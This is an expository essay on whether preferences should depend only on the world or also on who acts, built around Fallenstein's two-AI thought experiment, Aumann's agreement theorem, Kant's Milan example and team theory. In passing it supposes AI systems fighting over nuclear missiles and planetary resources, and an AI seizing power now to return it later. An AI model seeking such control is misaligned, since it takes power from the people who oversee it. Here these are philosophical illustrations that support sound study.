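# Whether preferences should be about the world or may depend on who is acting

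## Preferences, outcomes and the word "I"

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Most of the theory deals with one agent at a time, and then it rarely matters whether she expresses a wish as "I should be safe" or uses her own name. The wording matters a good deal when there are two agents. If Alice and Carol both want Carol to be safe, they want the same thing, but if each wants "my safety", they are using the same words for different wishes.

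In 2012 the decision theorist Benja Fallenstein argued that a consistent direction for steering the future can depend only on features of the world, not on which agent is steering. The central example is two AI systems that share all their preferences and beliefs but control different resources, and may still have a conflict of interest. Philosophers had worked on related questions for decades, such as whether a parent may put her own child first and what the word "I" adds to a full description of the facts.

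### Preferences and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". The evaluation is subjective in that it belongs to an agent, but X and Y need not involve that agent. Alice may prefer that a river on another continent stay clean, even though the river has nothing to do with her. Preferences need not be selfish either. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a man who would rather sacrifice his own life than allow his child to die, which is a legitimate preference in decision theory.

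People want some things for their own sake and others as a means. Someone who prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks probably wants the wood for a fire, and might prefer the bricks if she were building a shelter. Her preference for wood is instrumental, while her preference for being warm is final, or at least closer to final. Fallenstein's argument concerns only final preferences, because instrumental ones differ between agents for uninteresting reasons. Two sisters who both want their mother to be warm may want different things from the shop because one of them already owns a stove.

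Beliefs come in as probabilities. An agent's prior is the probability she gives to a claim before she sees some piece of evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives to it afterwards. To compare two acts, she takes the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how strongly she prefers it), multiplies it by the probability that the act leads to that outcome, and adds up the results:

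$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,u(o)$$

The sum is the expected utility of act A, and according to the theory, one should choose the act with the highest expected utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and being dry with her hands free is worth 10. She thinks rain has a probability of 0.6. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

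Suppose she reached 0.6 by updating on evidence. She woke up with a prior of one third for rain, then saw a dark cloud of a kind three times as likely before rain as before a dry day. Bayes's rule multiplies her odds of 1 to 2 by three, giving 3 to 2, or a posterior of 0.6. Before she saw the cloud, leaving the umbrella at home was the better choice, worth about 6.7. Seeing it changed her best act without changing her tastes. So when two agents disagree about what to do, the first thing to check is whether they merely believe different things. If they have the same prior and the same evidence, they have the same posterior, and their disagreement must have another explanation.

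The walker's choice depends on how far apart she values the three outcomes, as well as on how she ranks them. If a dry walk with the umbrella is worth 4, a wet walk 2 and a dry walk without it 8, her ranking is unchanged, but taking the umbrella now gives 4 and leaving it gives 4.4. It is therefore fair to ask where such numbers come from.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. They started from an agent who ranks lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible prizes with a probability for each, and they put conditions on the ranking. Abram Demski lists four:

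- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble on A or C is at least as good as the same gamble with B in A's place, and the converse holds too.

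If an agent's ranking of lotteries meets all four conditions, a utility function represents it. This function gives each prize a number so that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to assign numbers to preferences. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok must be 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The numbers can't be used to tell whether one person enjoys Cardiff more than another does.

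Not everyone accepts that reason demands these conditions. Completeness is probably the hardest to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, and it is not clear that she is making a mistake. Fallenstein needs less than the full theorem, since a "direction for steering" is just a complete and transitive ranking of probability distributions over outcomes. Fallenstein adds independence as a requirement of coherence, and continuity mostly for convenience.

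The proof works for any prizes. An agent who cares only about his own comfort can satisfy all four conditions, and so can one who cares only about a distant river. The theorem constrains how a single agent's choices relate to one another, but it cannot by itself determine whether the description of a prize may include the word "I".

### What an outcome contains

So far "outcome" has meant something like the prize in a lottery. Fallenstein defines it more exactly, as all the information about a world that matters to the agent's final preferences. A world is a complete description of everything that happens, past, present and future, including who does what. Almost nobody has a final preference about how the atoms in the sun will be arranged tomorrow, so worlds that differ only in that arrangement have the same outcome. If the function o maps each world w to its outcome, and u gives each outcome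 its utility, then the utility of a world is U(w) = u(o(w)).

Fallenstein then requires the agent to be indifferent between two acts whenever they give the same probabilities to the same outcomes. This is less restrictive than it looks, because the agent decides what goes into an outcome. Suppose a parent has one old car and two children, and does not mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than pick one. If the only outcomes are "the older child gets the car" and "the younger child gets the car", the parent violates independence, which does not allow a mixture of two equally good prizes to be better than either. Fallenstein replies that these outcomes are too coarse. If the parent cares about the toss, then "the younger child got the car after a coin toss" and "the younger child got the car because I chose her" are different outcomes, and the violation disappears.

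The options that an agent turned down can also be part of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a polite dinner guest, Erna. When the only fruit left in the basket is an apple, she takes nothing. When there is also an orange, she takes the apple. Erna doesn't want to empty her host's basket, so the outcome includes whether she empties it as well as what she eats. If the outcomes were described only as "apple" and "no apple", adding the orange would reverse her preference for no apparent reason. The encyclopedia reports the philosopher John Broome's view of such cases. If the other options affect how the agent sees this one, its description should include that, and if they don't, they should make no difference to its rank.

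A world therefore includes the past, what agents do, and what they could have done but did not. This makes the view that preferences should be about the world much weaker than the view that only the final state counts. Consider a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents each time she trades for a stamp she prefers. After three trades she has stamp A again and is 30 cents poorer. If she cares only about her stamps and her money at the end of the day, she has wasted 30 cents. If she loves haggling, she has paid only 30 cents for an afternoon she enjoyed, and a complete description of the world includes that afternoon.

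Some writers on AI safety distinguish preferences over future states from all other preferences. Preferences over future states depend only on how things stand after a course of action is over, typically long after. The standard example of the other kind is the wish that human beings remain in control of an AI system. A system that cared only about who is in control in the far future could seize power now and hand it back later, whereas someone who wants people to remain in control cares about the years in between.

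That line has nothing to do with the word "I". A preference can fall on either side of it and still mention the agent or not, so all four combinations are possible:

| | Does not mention the agent | Mentions the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only a later state counts | Carol is alive in 2050 | I am alive in 2050 |
| The course of events counts too | Carol never tells a lie | I never tell a lie |

Fallenstein objects to the preferences in the right-hand column. Both preferences in the left-hand column are about the world, including the one about Carol's conduct over her whole life.

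### Who "I" refers to

Words such as "I", "here" and "now" are indexical, meaning that what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. "Carol is safe" is true or false of a given world no matter who says it, but "I am safe" is about Carol when Carol says it and about Alice when Alice says it, so its truth can depend on the speaker.

A world-based preference gives each world one rank, whichever agent acts on it, and a function of one variable, U(w), is enough to write it down. An indexical preference needs a second variable for the agent, V(w, a). Take two worlds. In the first, Carol is safe and Alice is in danger; in the second, it is the other way round. Score a world 1 if the sentence is true there and 0 if it is false:

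| World | "Carol is safe": U(w) | "I am safe", Carol acting: V(w, Carol) | "I am safe", Alice acting: V(w, Alice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol safe, Alice in danger | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice safe, Carol in danger | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third columns are identical, so if Carol knows who she is, someone who watches only her can't tell which of the two preferences she has. The preferences lead to different behavior when Alice has them, because she protects Carol if she has U and herself if she has V. V is a rule that produces a ranking of worlds for each agent, and it becomes an ordinary ranking once a name is put in its second place.

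It would be easy to mistake this for the difference between selfish and unselfish people. "My child is safe" is indexical and may be entirely unselfish. And Carol could have a selfish preference that is world-based, if what she wants is for Carol, under that name, to be safe, and if she would go on wanting it even on discovering that she was someone else. (Few people are like that, which is some reason to think that ordinary self-concern really is indexical.)

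Moral philosophers call this the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral aims. An aim is agent-relative if its statement refers back to the person who has it, as in "my child is safe", and agent-neutral if it does not, as in "every child is safe".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains that philosophers have drawn this distinction in several ways that do not quite match. The main versions still fit the notation well. Thomas Nagel's version depends on the general principle behind a reason. Suppose a person has reason to phone a friend. If the principle is "if an act will make someone happy, then p has reason to promote it", the person p appears only as the one who has the reason, and a stranger's happiness would have counted just as much. If the principle is "if an act will make *p's friend* happy, then p has reason to promote it", p also appears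 in the condition, and the reason is agent-relative. This extra p plays the same role as the a in V(w, a). According to Derek Parfit, an agent-neutral moral theory gives everyone common aims, while an agent-relative theory gives different agents different aims. Egoism is agent-relative because it holds that each person should promote his own welfare, and utilitarianism is agent-neutral because it holds that everyone should promote welfare no matter whose it is.

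Replacing the word "me" in a preference can change what its holder pursues. On one view of facts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, "having a beer now would make me happy" reports the same fact as a sentence that gives the drinker's initials and the exact time. But a preference has to guide whoever holds it, and "me" can be translated in more than one way. If one person's name replaces it, every agent who adopts the preference will work for that person's happiness, while replacing it with "everyone" removes the special concern for oneself. Some philosophers also doubt that a world alone can capture a thought about oneself, so they use centred worlds, in which one individual is marked.

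Suppose an agent ranks worlds by V(w, a), and the ranking changes with a, the agent who is acting. To steer the future in a consistent direction, must the agent replace V with some U(w) that ranks worlds the same way whoever is acting? Or can each agent who follows V be fully consistent but want something different from the others?

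## Alice's AI and Carol's AI: the original argument

Fallenstein uses a short story to argue that an agent needs a utility function over worlds, U(w), to have a direction in which to steer. Alice and Carol each own an AI system, and by luck their programmers gave both systems the same preferences and prior. The AIs talk to each other, so they end up with the same posterior too. But they control different things. Alice's AI now runs the stock markets, and Carol's AI holds all the nuclear weapons on Earth and guards them closely.

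Neither AI wants to blow up the Earth. Alice's AI couldn't do it anyway, and it couldn't bribe Carol's AI to do it, because Carol's AI doesn't want to either. So far they have nothing to fight over. Alice's AI can be content to leave the missiles with Carol's AI, which will do with them what Alice's AI would have done.

Now suppose that what each AI wants depends on whether it *could* blow up the Earth. That may be an odd thing to care about, but a preference can depend on it, because an outcome can include what an agent could have done but did not. Only Carol's AI could blow up the Earth, so the preference the two AIs share gives them different aims. They therefore have a conflict of interest, meaning that they rank some of the available joint courses of action differently. In the simplest case, each AI wants to be the one that holds the missiles, without intending to fire them. Only one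 of them can hold all the missiles, so they would struggle over them despite having the same preferences and agreeing about all the facts.

Fallenstein's point is not just that such a struggle would be sad. The question was what it means to steer the future in a consistent direction, and these two AIs don't seem to be heading the same way. Surely, Fallenstein writes, a direction should depend only on features of the world, and not on which agent is "at the rudder". The argument has five steps:

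1. The same formula describes what each AI wants.
2. The AIs have the same beliefs about the world.
3. They have a conflict of interest.
4. Two agents who steer in the same direction and have the same beliefs about the world have no conflict of interest.
5. So the AIs steer in different directions, and the formula they share does not by itself determine a direction.

Steps 1 to 3 describe the story, and the argument depends mainly on step 4. Step 2 rules out the possibility that the AIs disagree only because they have different information. Two walkers with the same tastes can disagree about taking an umbrella because only one of them has seen the dark cloud. If the AIs disagreed for that kind of reason, we could learn nothing about their preferences from it.

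### How the AIs come to share their beliefs

Fallenstein gives the AIs a common posterior on the grounds that Bayesians (agents who update by Bayes's rule) cannot agree to disagree. This idea comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because both people must know the fact, each must know that the other knows it, each must know that the other knows that, and so on without end.

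The economist Annie Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a short proof. List the possible states of the world. An agent's evidence sorts these states into groups, and the agent learns only which group contains the true state. Let M be the smallest set of states that contains the true one and that consists of whole groups for Alice's AI and also of whole groups for Carol's AI. Anything that is common knowledge between them holds in every state in M. So if it is common knowledge that Alice's AI gives event E the probability q, it gives E that probability in each of its groups inside M. For each such group G,

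$$P(E \cap G) = q\,P(G)$$

Summing over the groups in M gives P(E ∩ M) = q P(M). If Carol's AI assigns E the probability r, the same reasoning gives P(E ∩ M) = r P(M). The two AIs share the prior P, and P(M) is not zero, so q = r.

The theorem requires more than each agent knowing the other's probability. In an example adapted from Liang, there are four equally likely states, and the true one is state 2. Alice's AI learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Carol's AI learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. Alice's AI gives a probability of 1/2 to the claim that the state is 1 or 4, Carol's AI gives it 1/3, and each can work out the other's probability. But Carol's AI cannot rule out state 3, where Alice's AI would not know whether Carol's AI gave the claim 1/3 or 1. Carol's AI therefore doesn't know that Alice's AI knows its probability, so the theorem does not apply.

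If the two AIs announce their numbers, they will agree after a few rounds. When Carol's AI says "1/3", Alice's AI can rule out state 4. Alice's AI says "1/2", but Carol's AI learns nothing from this, because Alice's AI would have said it in any state. In the second round both repeat their numbers, and this time Carol's AI does learn something. If the state were 3, Alice's AI would now know it and say "0". Carol's AI can therefore rule out state 3 as well, and it moves to 1/2.

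Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this always works when the agents have a common prior and each agent's evidence sorts the states into finitely many groups. They also showed that the agents can repeat the same conflicting numbers for any finite number of rounds before they agree.

Even so, Fallenstein's argument needs more than agreement on one claim. In another of Liang's examples, the true state is 1, one agent knows that it is in {1, 2} and the other knows that it is in {1, 3}. Both give "the state is 1 or 4" a probability of 1/2, and announcing their probabilities for that claim again won't change them. If they had exchanged evidence, they would have known that the state was 1 and that the claim was true. They also still disagree about other claims. The first agent is certain that the state is 1 or 2, while the second gives that a probability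 of 1/2. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that exchanging posteriors almost always leads to the answer the agents would have reached by exchanging evidence. But the two AIs have to expect the same results from every possible plan, so it is safer to let them exchange all their evidence. With the same prior and the same evidence, they have the same posterior for every claim about the world, and the argument doesn't need Aumann's theorem.

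That also avoids a dispute about how much the theorem assumes. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four unstated assumptions in Aumann's proof. It must be common knowledge which prior the agents share, that they update it by Bayes's rule, that an agent who knows something knows that she knows it, and that the agents update only on truths. If any one of these is weakened in a natural way, people with a common prior can have common knowledge of each other's probabilities and still disagree. Lederman has in mind scientists who have argued in print for decades, or jurors at the end of a long trial, and for them the assumptions are strong. But Fallenstein's AIs are in a thought experiment, so we can suppose that each has read the other's program and evidence.

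However much the two AIs talk, Carol's AI will remain certain of "I control the missiles", and Alice's AI will remain certain that the sentence would be false if Alice's AI said it. These beliefs are consistent because "I" refers to a different AI in each case, and both AIs are certain that Carol's AI controls the missiles. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to "I control the missiles" because it covers claims whose truth depends on the state of the world and not on who is considering them.

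The philosopher Michael Caie showed in *Agreement Theorems for Self-Locating Belief* (2016) that Aumann's theorem fails for agents with beliefs about who they are, and that it can fail even for claims that are only about the world. An agent who may have been copied, for example, might not know which copy it is. In Fallenstein's story, though, each AI knows which one it is, so for Carol's AI, "I control the missiles" adds no information about the world beyond "Carol's AI controls the missiles." The AIs can therefore have the same beliefs about the world and differ only in their place in it. That place is an input to preferences of the form V(w, a), but not to those of the form U(w).

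### Paperclips and staples

Qiaochu Yuan, who commented on the post, was not convinced. He thought the two AIs might make different decisions for game-theoretic reasons, without trying to steer the future in different directions. Fallenstein replied with a clearer version of the story, showing what the AIs disagree about.

Above all, both AIs want the Earth not to be blown up. They also share a second preference, which depends on whether the AI holding it can blow up the Earth within the next month. If it can, it wants as many paperclips as possible, and if it can't, it wants as many staples as possible. (Paperclips are a stock example of an arbitrary goal in writing about AI, and staples serve here as a second one.) Carol's AI therefore wants paperclips because it has the missiles, while Alice's AI has none and wants staples.

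Fallenstein then imagines a freak accident two months later that destroys one of the AIs. If Carol's AI survives, it fills the world with paperclips, and if Alice's AI survives, it fills the world with staples. The one-month deadline ensures that the AIs' aims are fixed before the accident, so Alice's AI does not switch to paperclips if it picks up the missiles afterwards.

For example, suppose the month has passed, only Carol's AI was able to blow up the Earth, and nobody did. Ten units of matter remain, and each can become one paperclip or one staple. Each AI controls five units. V(w, a) is the number of paperclips in world w if agent a was able to blow up the Earth during the month, and the number of staples otherwise.

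| Carol's AI makes | Alice's AI makes | Paperclips | Staples | Utility for Carol's AI | Utility for Alice's AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Paperclips | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Paperclips | Staples | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Staples | Paperclips | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Staples | Staples | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Carol's AI gets five more by making paperclips, and Alice's AI gets five more by making staples, whatever the other does. They finish with five of each, and neither can do better except at the other's expense.

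Fallenstein considers a deal in which the survivor of the accident carries on the other's work, but doubts that the AIs would have a reason to sign it. Suppose the accident is equally likely to destroy either AI, and the survivor gets all ten units. Without a deal, Carol's AI expects 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5 paperclips. If the deal requires the survivor to make five of each, Carol's AI gets 5 paperclips for certain. The AIs are not risk-averse, since the tenth paperclip is worth as much to Carol's AI as the first, so they gain nothing from the certainty. If they did sign, they would be trading with each other, as people with opposed interests often do.

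Before the month is over, a stranger solution is for Carol's AI to give Alice's AI enough missiles to destroy the Earth. Both AIs could then destroy it, so both would count paperclips, and each could get 10 by the scoring used here. Fallenstein doesn't say how an AI compares ten paperclips when it has the missiles to ten staples when it doesn't, so it's unclear whether they would want this bargain. If Carol's AI kept the missiles to itself, the two AIs would still rank the four rows of the table differently.

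With "some AI" in place of "I", the preference becomes "if some AI is able to blow up the Earth within the next month, there should be as many paperclips as possible, and otherwise as many staples as possible". Carol's AI is able, so the condition holds whichever AI evaluates it, and both want paperclips. The four rows of the table are now worth 10, 5, 5 and 0 to each of them, so they both make paperclips and get 10. If an accident destroys one of them, the other keeps making paperclips without any deal. Alice's AI still knows that it has no missiles, but this no longer affects what it wants.

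The wording "if every AI is able" would also have ended the conflict. Alice's AI is not able, so the condition would fail and both AIs would make staples. Because the two wordings lead the AIs to make different things, whoever writes the preference has to decide which one she meant.

### Why the conflict disappears

The result does not depend on paperclips or on there being ten units of matter. Let a policy be a complete plan for one AI, covering what it will do in every situation it might face, and let a joint policy π consist of one policy for each AI. AI number i gives world w the probability Pᵢ(w | π) if they carry out π, so the expected utility of π for that AI is

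$$EU_i(\pi) = \sum_{w} P_i(w \mid \pi)\,U_i(w)$$

If both AIs have the same beliefs about what each joint policy leads to, P₁ and P₂ are the same function. If they also have the same world-based preference, U₁ and U₂ are the same function too. Every term in the sum is then the same for both AIs, so EU₁(π) = EU₂(π) for every joint policy π. The AIs therefore rank all joint policies in the same order and have no conflict of interest.

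Game theorists call this a common-payoff game, because every combination of choices gives all the players the same payoff. Fallenstein calls it a partnership game, and thinks that "steering the future in the same direction" should mean that the agents are playing one.

The AIs' resources affect which policies they can carry out, and therefore which joint policies are available. If we gave the missiles to Alice's AI and the stock markets to Carol's, the available joint policies would change, but the AIs would still agree about which was best. They could agree and still act differently, with Alice's AI trading shares while Carol's AI guards silos. Yuan was therefore right that different decisions don't prove different directions. The evidence for different directions is that the AIs rank the same joint policies differently.

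A common payoff doesn't guarantee success either. Two friends who want to meet but can't contact each other may go to different cafés. They fail to coordinate even though they want the same thing.

With an indexical preference, the AIs can have the same beliefs and still disagree about joint policies. The difference between their expected utilities is

$$EU_{\text{Carol}}(\pi) - EU_{\text{Alice}}(\pi) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid \pi)\,\bigl[V(w,\text{Carol}) - V(w,\text{Alice})\bigr]$$

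where the names stand for the two AIs. In the table, the bracket is the number of paperclips minus the number of staples. It is 10 in the top row and −10 in the bottom row, and the AIs rank those two rows in opposite orders.

Agents with an indexical preference don't always conflict. If the bracket has the same value in every world that might come about, they rank all the joint policies the same way. For example, two climbers on one rope may each want "my safety", and if they will either both live or both die, they will agree about every move. But this agreement depends on the rope, and if one climber could save himself by cutting it, their interests would conflict, even though their beliefs about the mountain and the wording of their wish would be the same. Two climbers who both wanted as many people as possible to survive would agree with or without the rope, as long as they had the same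 beliefs.

### What the argument rests on

None of this shows that either AI is irrational. Take Carol's AI by itself. With its name in the second place, V(w, Carol's AI) is an ordinary utility function. Any two lotteries have expected utilities that can be compared, so the AI's preferences are complete and transitive. For a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise,

$$EU(pX + (1-p)Z) = p\,EU(X) + (1-p)\,EU(Z)$$

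If X is at least as good as Y, replacing X with Y in the mixture cannot make it better, as independence requires. The same equation gives continuity, because the mixture's value changes smoothly from Z's value to X's as p goes from 0 to 1. The same argument applies to Alice's AI, using V(w, Alice's AI). The axioms apply to one agent's ranking at a time, and each AI's ranking satisfies all of them.

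Anyone who tried to use either AI as a money pump, charging it for trades that lead back to where it started, would also fail, though this worked on the stamp collector. An agent that gives every world a numerical score can't have circular preferences like hers, because a world would have to score higher than itself.

Together, the AIs could lose money to a broker who charges Carol's AI a small fee to turn a staple into a paperclip, then charges Alice's AI a small fee to turn it back. If neither AI foresees what the other will do, the broker can repeat this until they run out of money. But neither AI is inconsistent. Neighbours who pay rival lawyers to move a fence back and forth are in the same position, and nobody would call either neighbour's preferences about the fence incoherent.

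The absence of a money pump wouldn't worry Fallenstein much, because Fallenstein never found money pumps fully convincing. An agent could limit its violations of an axiom to situations where nobody could exploit them. Fallenstein instead defends the axioms as conditions for having a consistent direction in which to steer. This makes the meaning of "direction" even more important, which brings us back to step 4, the claim that agents who share a direction and their beliefs about the world have no conflict of interest.

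If a direction is by definition a ranking of probability distributions over outcomes, step 4 is true and the conclusion follows. The AIs rank distributions over paperclips and staples differently, so they have different directions. But then the story is less puzzling than it first appeared, because "the same preferences" can mean the same formula or the same ranking, and the AIs have the same formula but different rankings. Someone who sees nothing wrong with indexical preferences can accept all five steps and add that each AI steers consistently, though the two steer towards different things.

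In the comments, Fallenstein came close to accepting this. Fallenstein said that a rule telling Carol's AI to make paperclips and Alice's AI to make staples is a function that returns a coherent direction once you specify which AI is acting, rather than a coherent direction itself. Yuan had suggested that two AIs running the same program might count as steering in the same direction even while they fought over every resource on the planet. Fallenstein conceded that what "same direction" should mean was "only a definitional debate", and not a very interesting one, but still thought the concept was useful.

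The distinction seems useful for more than naming a kind of game. Fallenstein asks the reader to imagine writing down a formula that a powerful AI will follow. Suppose the writer is a designer who ranks worlds by some function W(w) and has to give both AIs the same formula. Let π* be the joint policy with the highest expected value of W among those the AIs could carry out. If she gives both of them W, and they share her beliefs and can coordinate, they will carry out π*. If she gives them an indexical formula instead, the joint policy they carry out can't be better than π* by her standards, because π* is the best one available.

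In the ten-unit case, a designer who wants paperclips gets ten by asking both AIs for paperclips, but only five by giving them the formula with "if I am able". A designer who wants five of each can get that either from the indexical formula or by asking for it directly. So a designer never gains by leaving "I" in the formula, provided she can write W down and the AIs can coordinate.

This is a better reason than the definition alone for keeping "I" out of a formula that someone else will follow. But it gives the designer no reason to be impartial. If Alice cares only about her own safety, then her W(w) is V(w, Alice), which is still a function of worlds. She should tell both AIs to "keep Alice safe." If she wrote "keep me safe" and each AI took "me" to mean itself, both would look after themselves instead of her.

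## Two kings who both want Milan: what counts as the same preference

Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V, who was also king of Spain, spent much of the 1520s fighting over Milan. According to an old joke, Francis pledged that whatever his brother Charles wanted, he wanted too. Kant's *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) uses the joke against philosophers who thought that the desire for happiness could be a universal practical law because everybody has it. Kant answers that each person wants his own happiness, so they do not all want the same thing. If everyone acted on that desire, the result would be "the extreme opposite of harmony". Two people's aims may happen to fit together, as those of two climbers on one rope do, but Kant doesn't think an accidental fit is enough for a law.

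The joke works because "wanting Milan" doesn't specify who should have it. If Francis had really wanted what Charles wanted, he would have wanted Charles to rule Milan, and they would have had no conflict over it.

### The same rule and the same ranking

Two agents have the same rule if one formula V(w, a) describes what each of them wants when he substitutes himself for a. They have the same ranking if they put all worlds, and all lotteries over worlds, in the same order. The kings share the rule "I should rule Milan", but their rankings differ because each prefers the world where he rules Milan to the world where the other king does.

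People can also share a ranking without sharing a rule. Charles wants "I rule Milan", and his loyal general wants "my emperor rules Milan". These are different rules, and Francis could adopt the general's without siding with Charles, because Francis has no emperor. But Charles and his general both want Charles to have the city, so neither has any reason to hide his troops from the other.

Kant's remedy is that my happiness can become the object of a law only if I include the happiness of others, which amounts to replacing "my" with "everyone's". He adds that even if all rational beings agreed about what pleases and pains them, self-love would still not be a law, because their agreement would be contingent. For Fallenstein, contingent agreement is enough, so if both kings happened to want Charles to rule Milan, they would be trying to bring about the same outcome, whatever their reasons.

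When economists assume that people have identical tastes, as they often do, they usually mean that people have the same rule. Suppose Anna and Ben divide ten loaves, and each person's utility is the square root of the number of loaves that person gets.

| Anna's loaves | Ben's loaves | Anna's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

One function describes both of them, but Anna ranks the rows from top to bottom and Ben ranks them from bottom to top. Their tastes are identical in the sense that swapping their shares would swap their utilities:

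$$V((x,y),\text{Anna}) = V((y,x),\text{Ben})$$

Knowing this lets an economist predict that Ben, with Anna's income and facing the same prices, would buy what she buys. But sharing the same tastes does not make them allies. With only one good, they have nothing to trade, and every loaf Anna gains is a loaf Ben loses. They would get on better if their tastes differed. If Anna liked only bread and Ben liked only wine, they could divide a supply of both without quarrelling.

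### Two monopolists

The same ambiguity lies behind Qiaochu Yuan's suggestion that two AIs running the same algorithm might be steering the same way even while fighting over every resource on the planet. Each AI wants all the resources for itself, so they are playing a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

He then argued that Fallenstein had to treat the two cases alike. The monopolists' algorithm refers to "this agent", and so do the preferences of Alice's AI and Carol's AI. In both cases, those words refer to a different AI for each agent. If that means the monopolists don't have the same preferences, then Alice's AI and Carol's AI don't either, and Fallenstein's story can't be about two AIs who conflict *despite* having the same preferences.

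Fallenstein essentially accepted that conclusion, but replied that such a rule returns a direction and is not itself one. For example, when a host tells the guests at a party to go home, each guest follows a definite route, but the instruction has no destination until we know which guest is following it.

Yuan also suggested replacing "this agent" in the preference with "an agent running this algorithm", which he thought should make the two AIs behave as if they were one. A monopolist that wanted some agent running its algorithm to own everything would be content for the other to own it. But "this algorithm" is indexical too. If Carol updates her AI overnight, and each AI takes the phrase to mean its own current program, the phrase refers to two different programs and the two AIs can start fighting again. To prevent that, the designer would have to put a full description of the original program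 into the preference, just as she could replace "me" with a name.

Much of this dispute is about words, as Fallenstein conceded, and neither side doubted that the monopolists would fight. But the two kinds of sameness support different predictions. Suppose one AI could hand everything it controls to an equally capable AI. If both know they share a ranking, neither minds which of them ends up in charge, but if they share only a rule, the handover could be a disaster for the AI that gives up control.

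Some later writers have adopted the stricter usage. A commenter on Richard Ngo's LessWrong post *Distributed vs Centralized Agents* explains how the decision theorist Wei Dai uses "the same values". On that usage, two robots with the same code and construction, facing each other, may have different utility functions if those functions refer to the robot running them.

### Teams

Since the 1950s, economists have studied agents who share a ranking. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, wanted a scientific theory of organisations and began with the team because it was a particularly simple case. Marschak and Radner (1972), quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006), define a team as an organisation whose members "have only common interests". Radner (2018) adds that team members also have common beliefs, but control different decisions and may act on different information.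 That is a fair description of Alice's AI and Carol's AI once we replace "I" with "some AI" in their preference.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, points out that a standard team has no incentive problem, because its members have no conflict of interest. Real employees often do, so he asks how an employer could get them to behave like a team anyway. One familiar method is profit-sharing. Employee i receives a fixed salary A and a positive share α of the firm's payoff:

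$$\text{pay}_i = \alpha_i \times \text{payoff} + A_i$$

Suppose a manager earns 30,000 plus 1% of profits, and a clerk earns 20,000 plus half a percent. Each cares only about "my pay", which is as indexical as "I rule Milan". But each one's pay is a rescaling of the firm's profits, as Fahrenheit is of Celsius, so both rank the firm's possible strategies in the same order. The contract aligns their interests, as the rope did for the climbers, but only while its terms last. It also assumes that they care only about pay. A clerk who would rather sleep than work gives up only half a percent of the profit lost through his sleeping, and his colleagues bear part of the loss.

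When a manager's reward depends on his own division instead, he may have a reason to lie. Groves describes a conglomerate whose head makes decisions based on the divisions' reports. A division may gain more from a false report than from an honest one, even though the firm as a whole loses. Team members have no such motive. In the discussion of Ngo's post, Wei Dai likewise says that agents who share the same values have no reason to lie to one another, or to do anything else that serves their own values at the others' expense.

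They can still fail. Suppose a storm has trapped ten hikers in a northern hut and six in a southern one. Two rescue crews can reach either hut, but it takes both crews to dig one out, and there is time for only one attempt. Both crews want to save as many people as possible, so each number below is the payoff for both.

| | Second crew goes north | Second crew goes south |
|---|---|---|
| First crew goes north | 10 | 0 |
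| First crew goes south | 0 | 6 |

The crews agree completely about which square is best. If their radios are dead, they may still split up, like the two friends who went to different cafés, and save nobody.

The crews may also both go south, for example if an old drill sends crews south in a storm and each expects the other to follow it. If one crew thinks the other will go north with probability p, it expects to save 10p people by going north and 6(1 − p) by going south. North is better only if p is more than 3/8. A crew that is 70% sure the other will go south should therefore go south too, and if both reason this way, they save six people instead of ten.

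Team theorists call a joint strategy person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the result by changing his own part while the others keep to theirs. *Team and Person-by-Person Optimality Conditions of Differential Decision Systems* (2013) compares this to a Nash equilibrium in a game where all players share one payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only his own choice. The best joint strategy is always person-by-person optimal, as *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) notes, because otherwise some member could improve on it. But a person-by-person optimal strategy need not be the best. "Both go south" is an example, since a crew that went north alone would save nobody.

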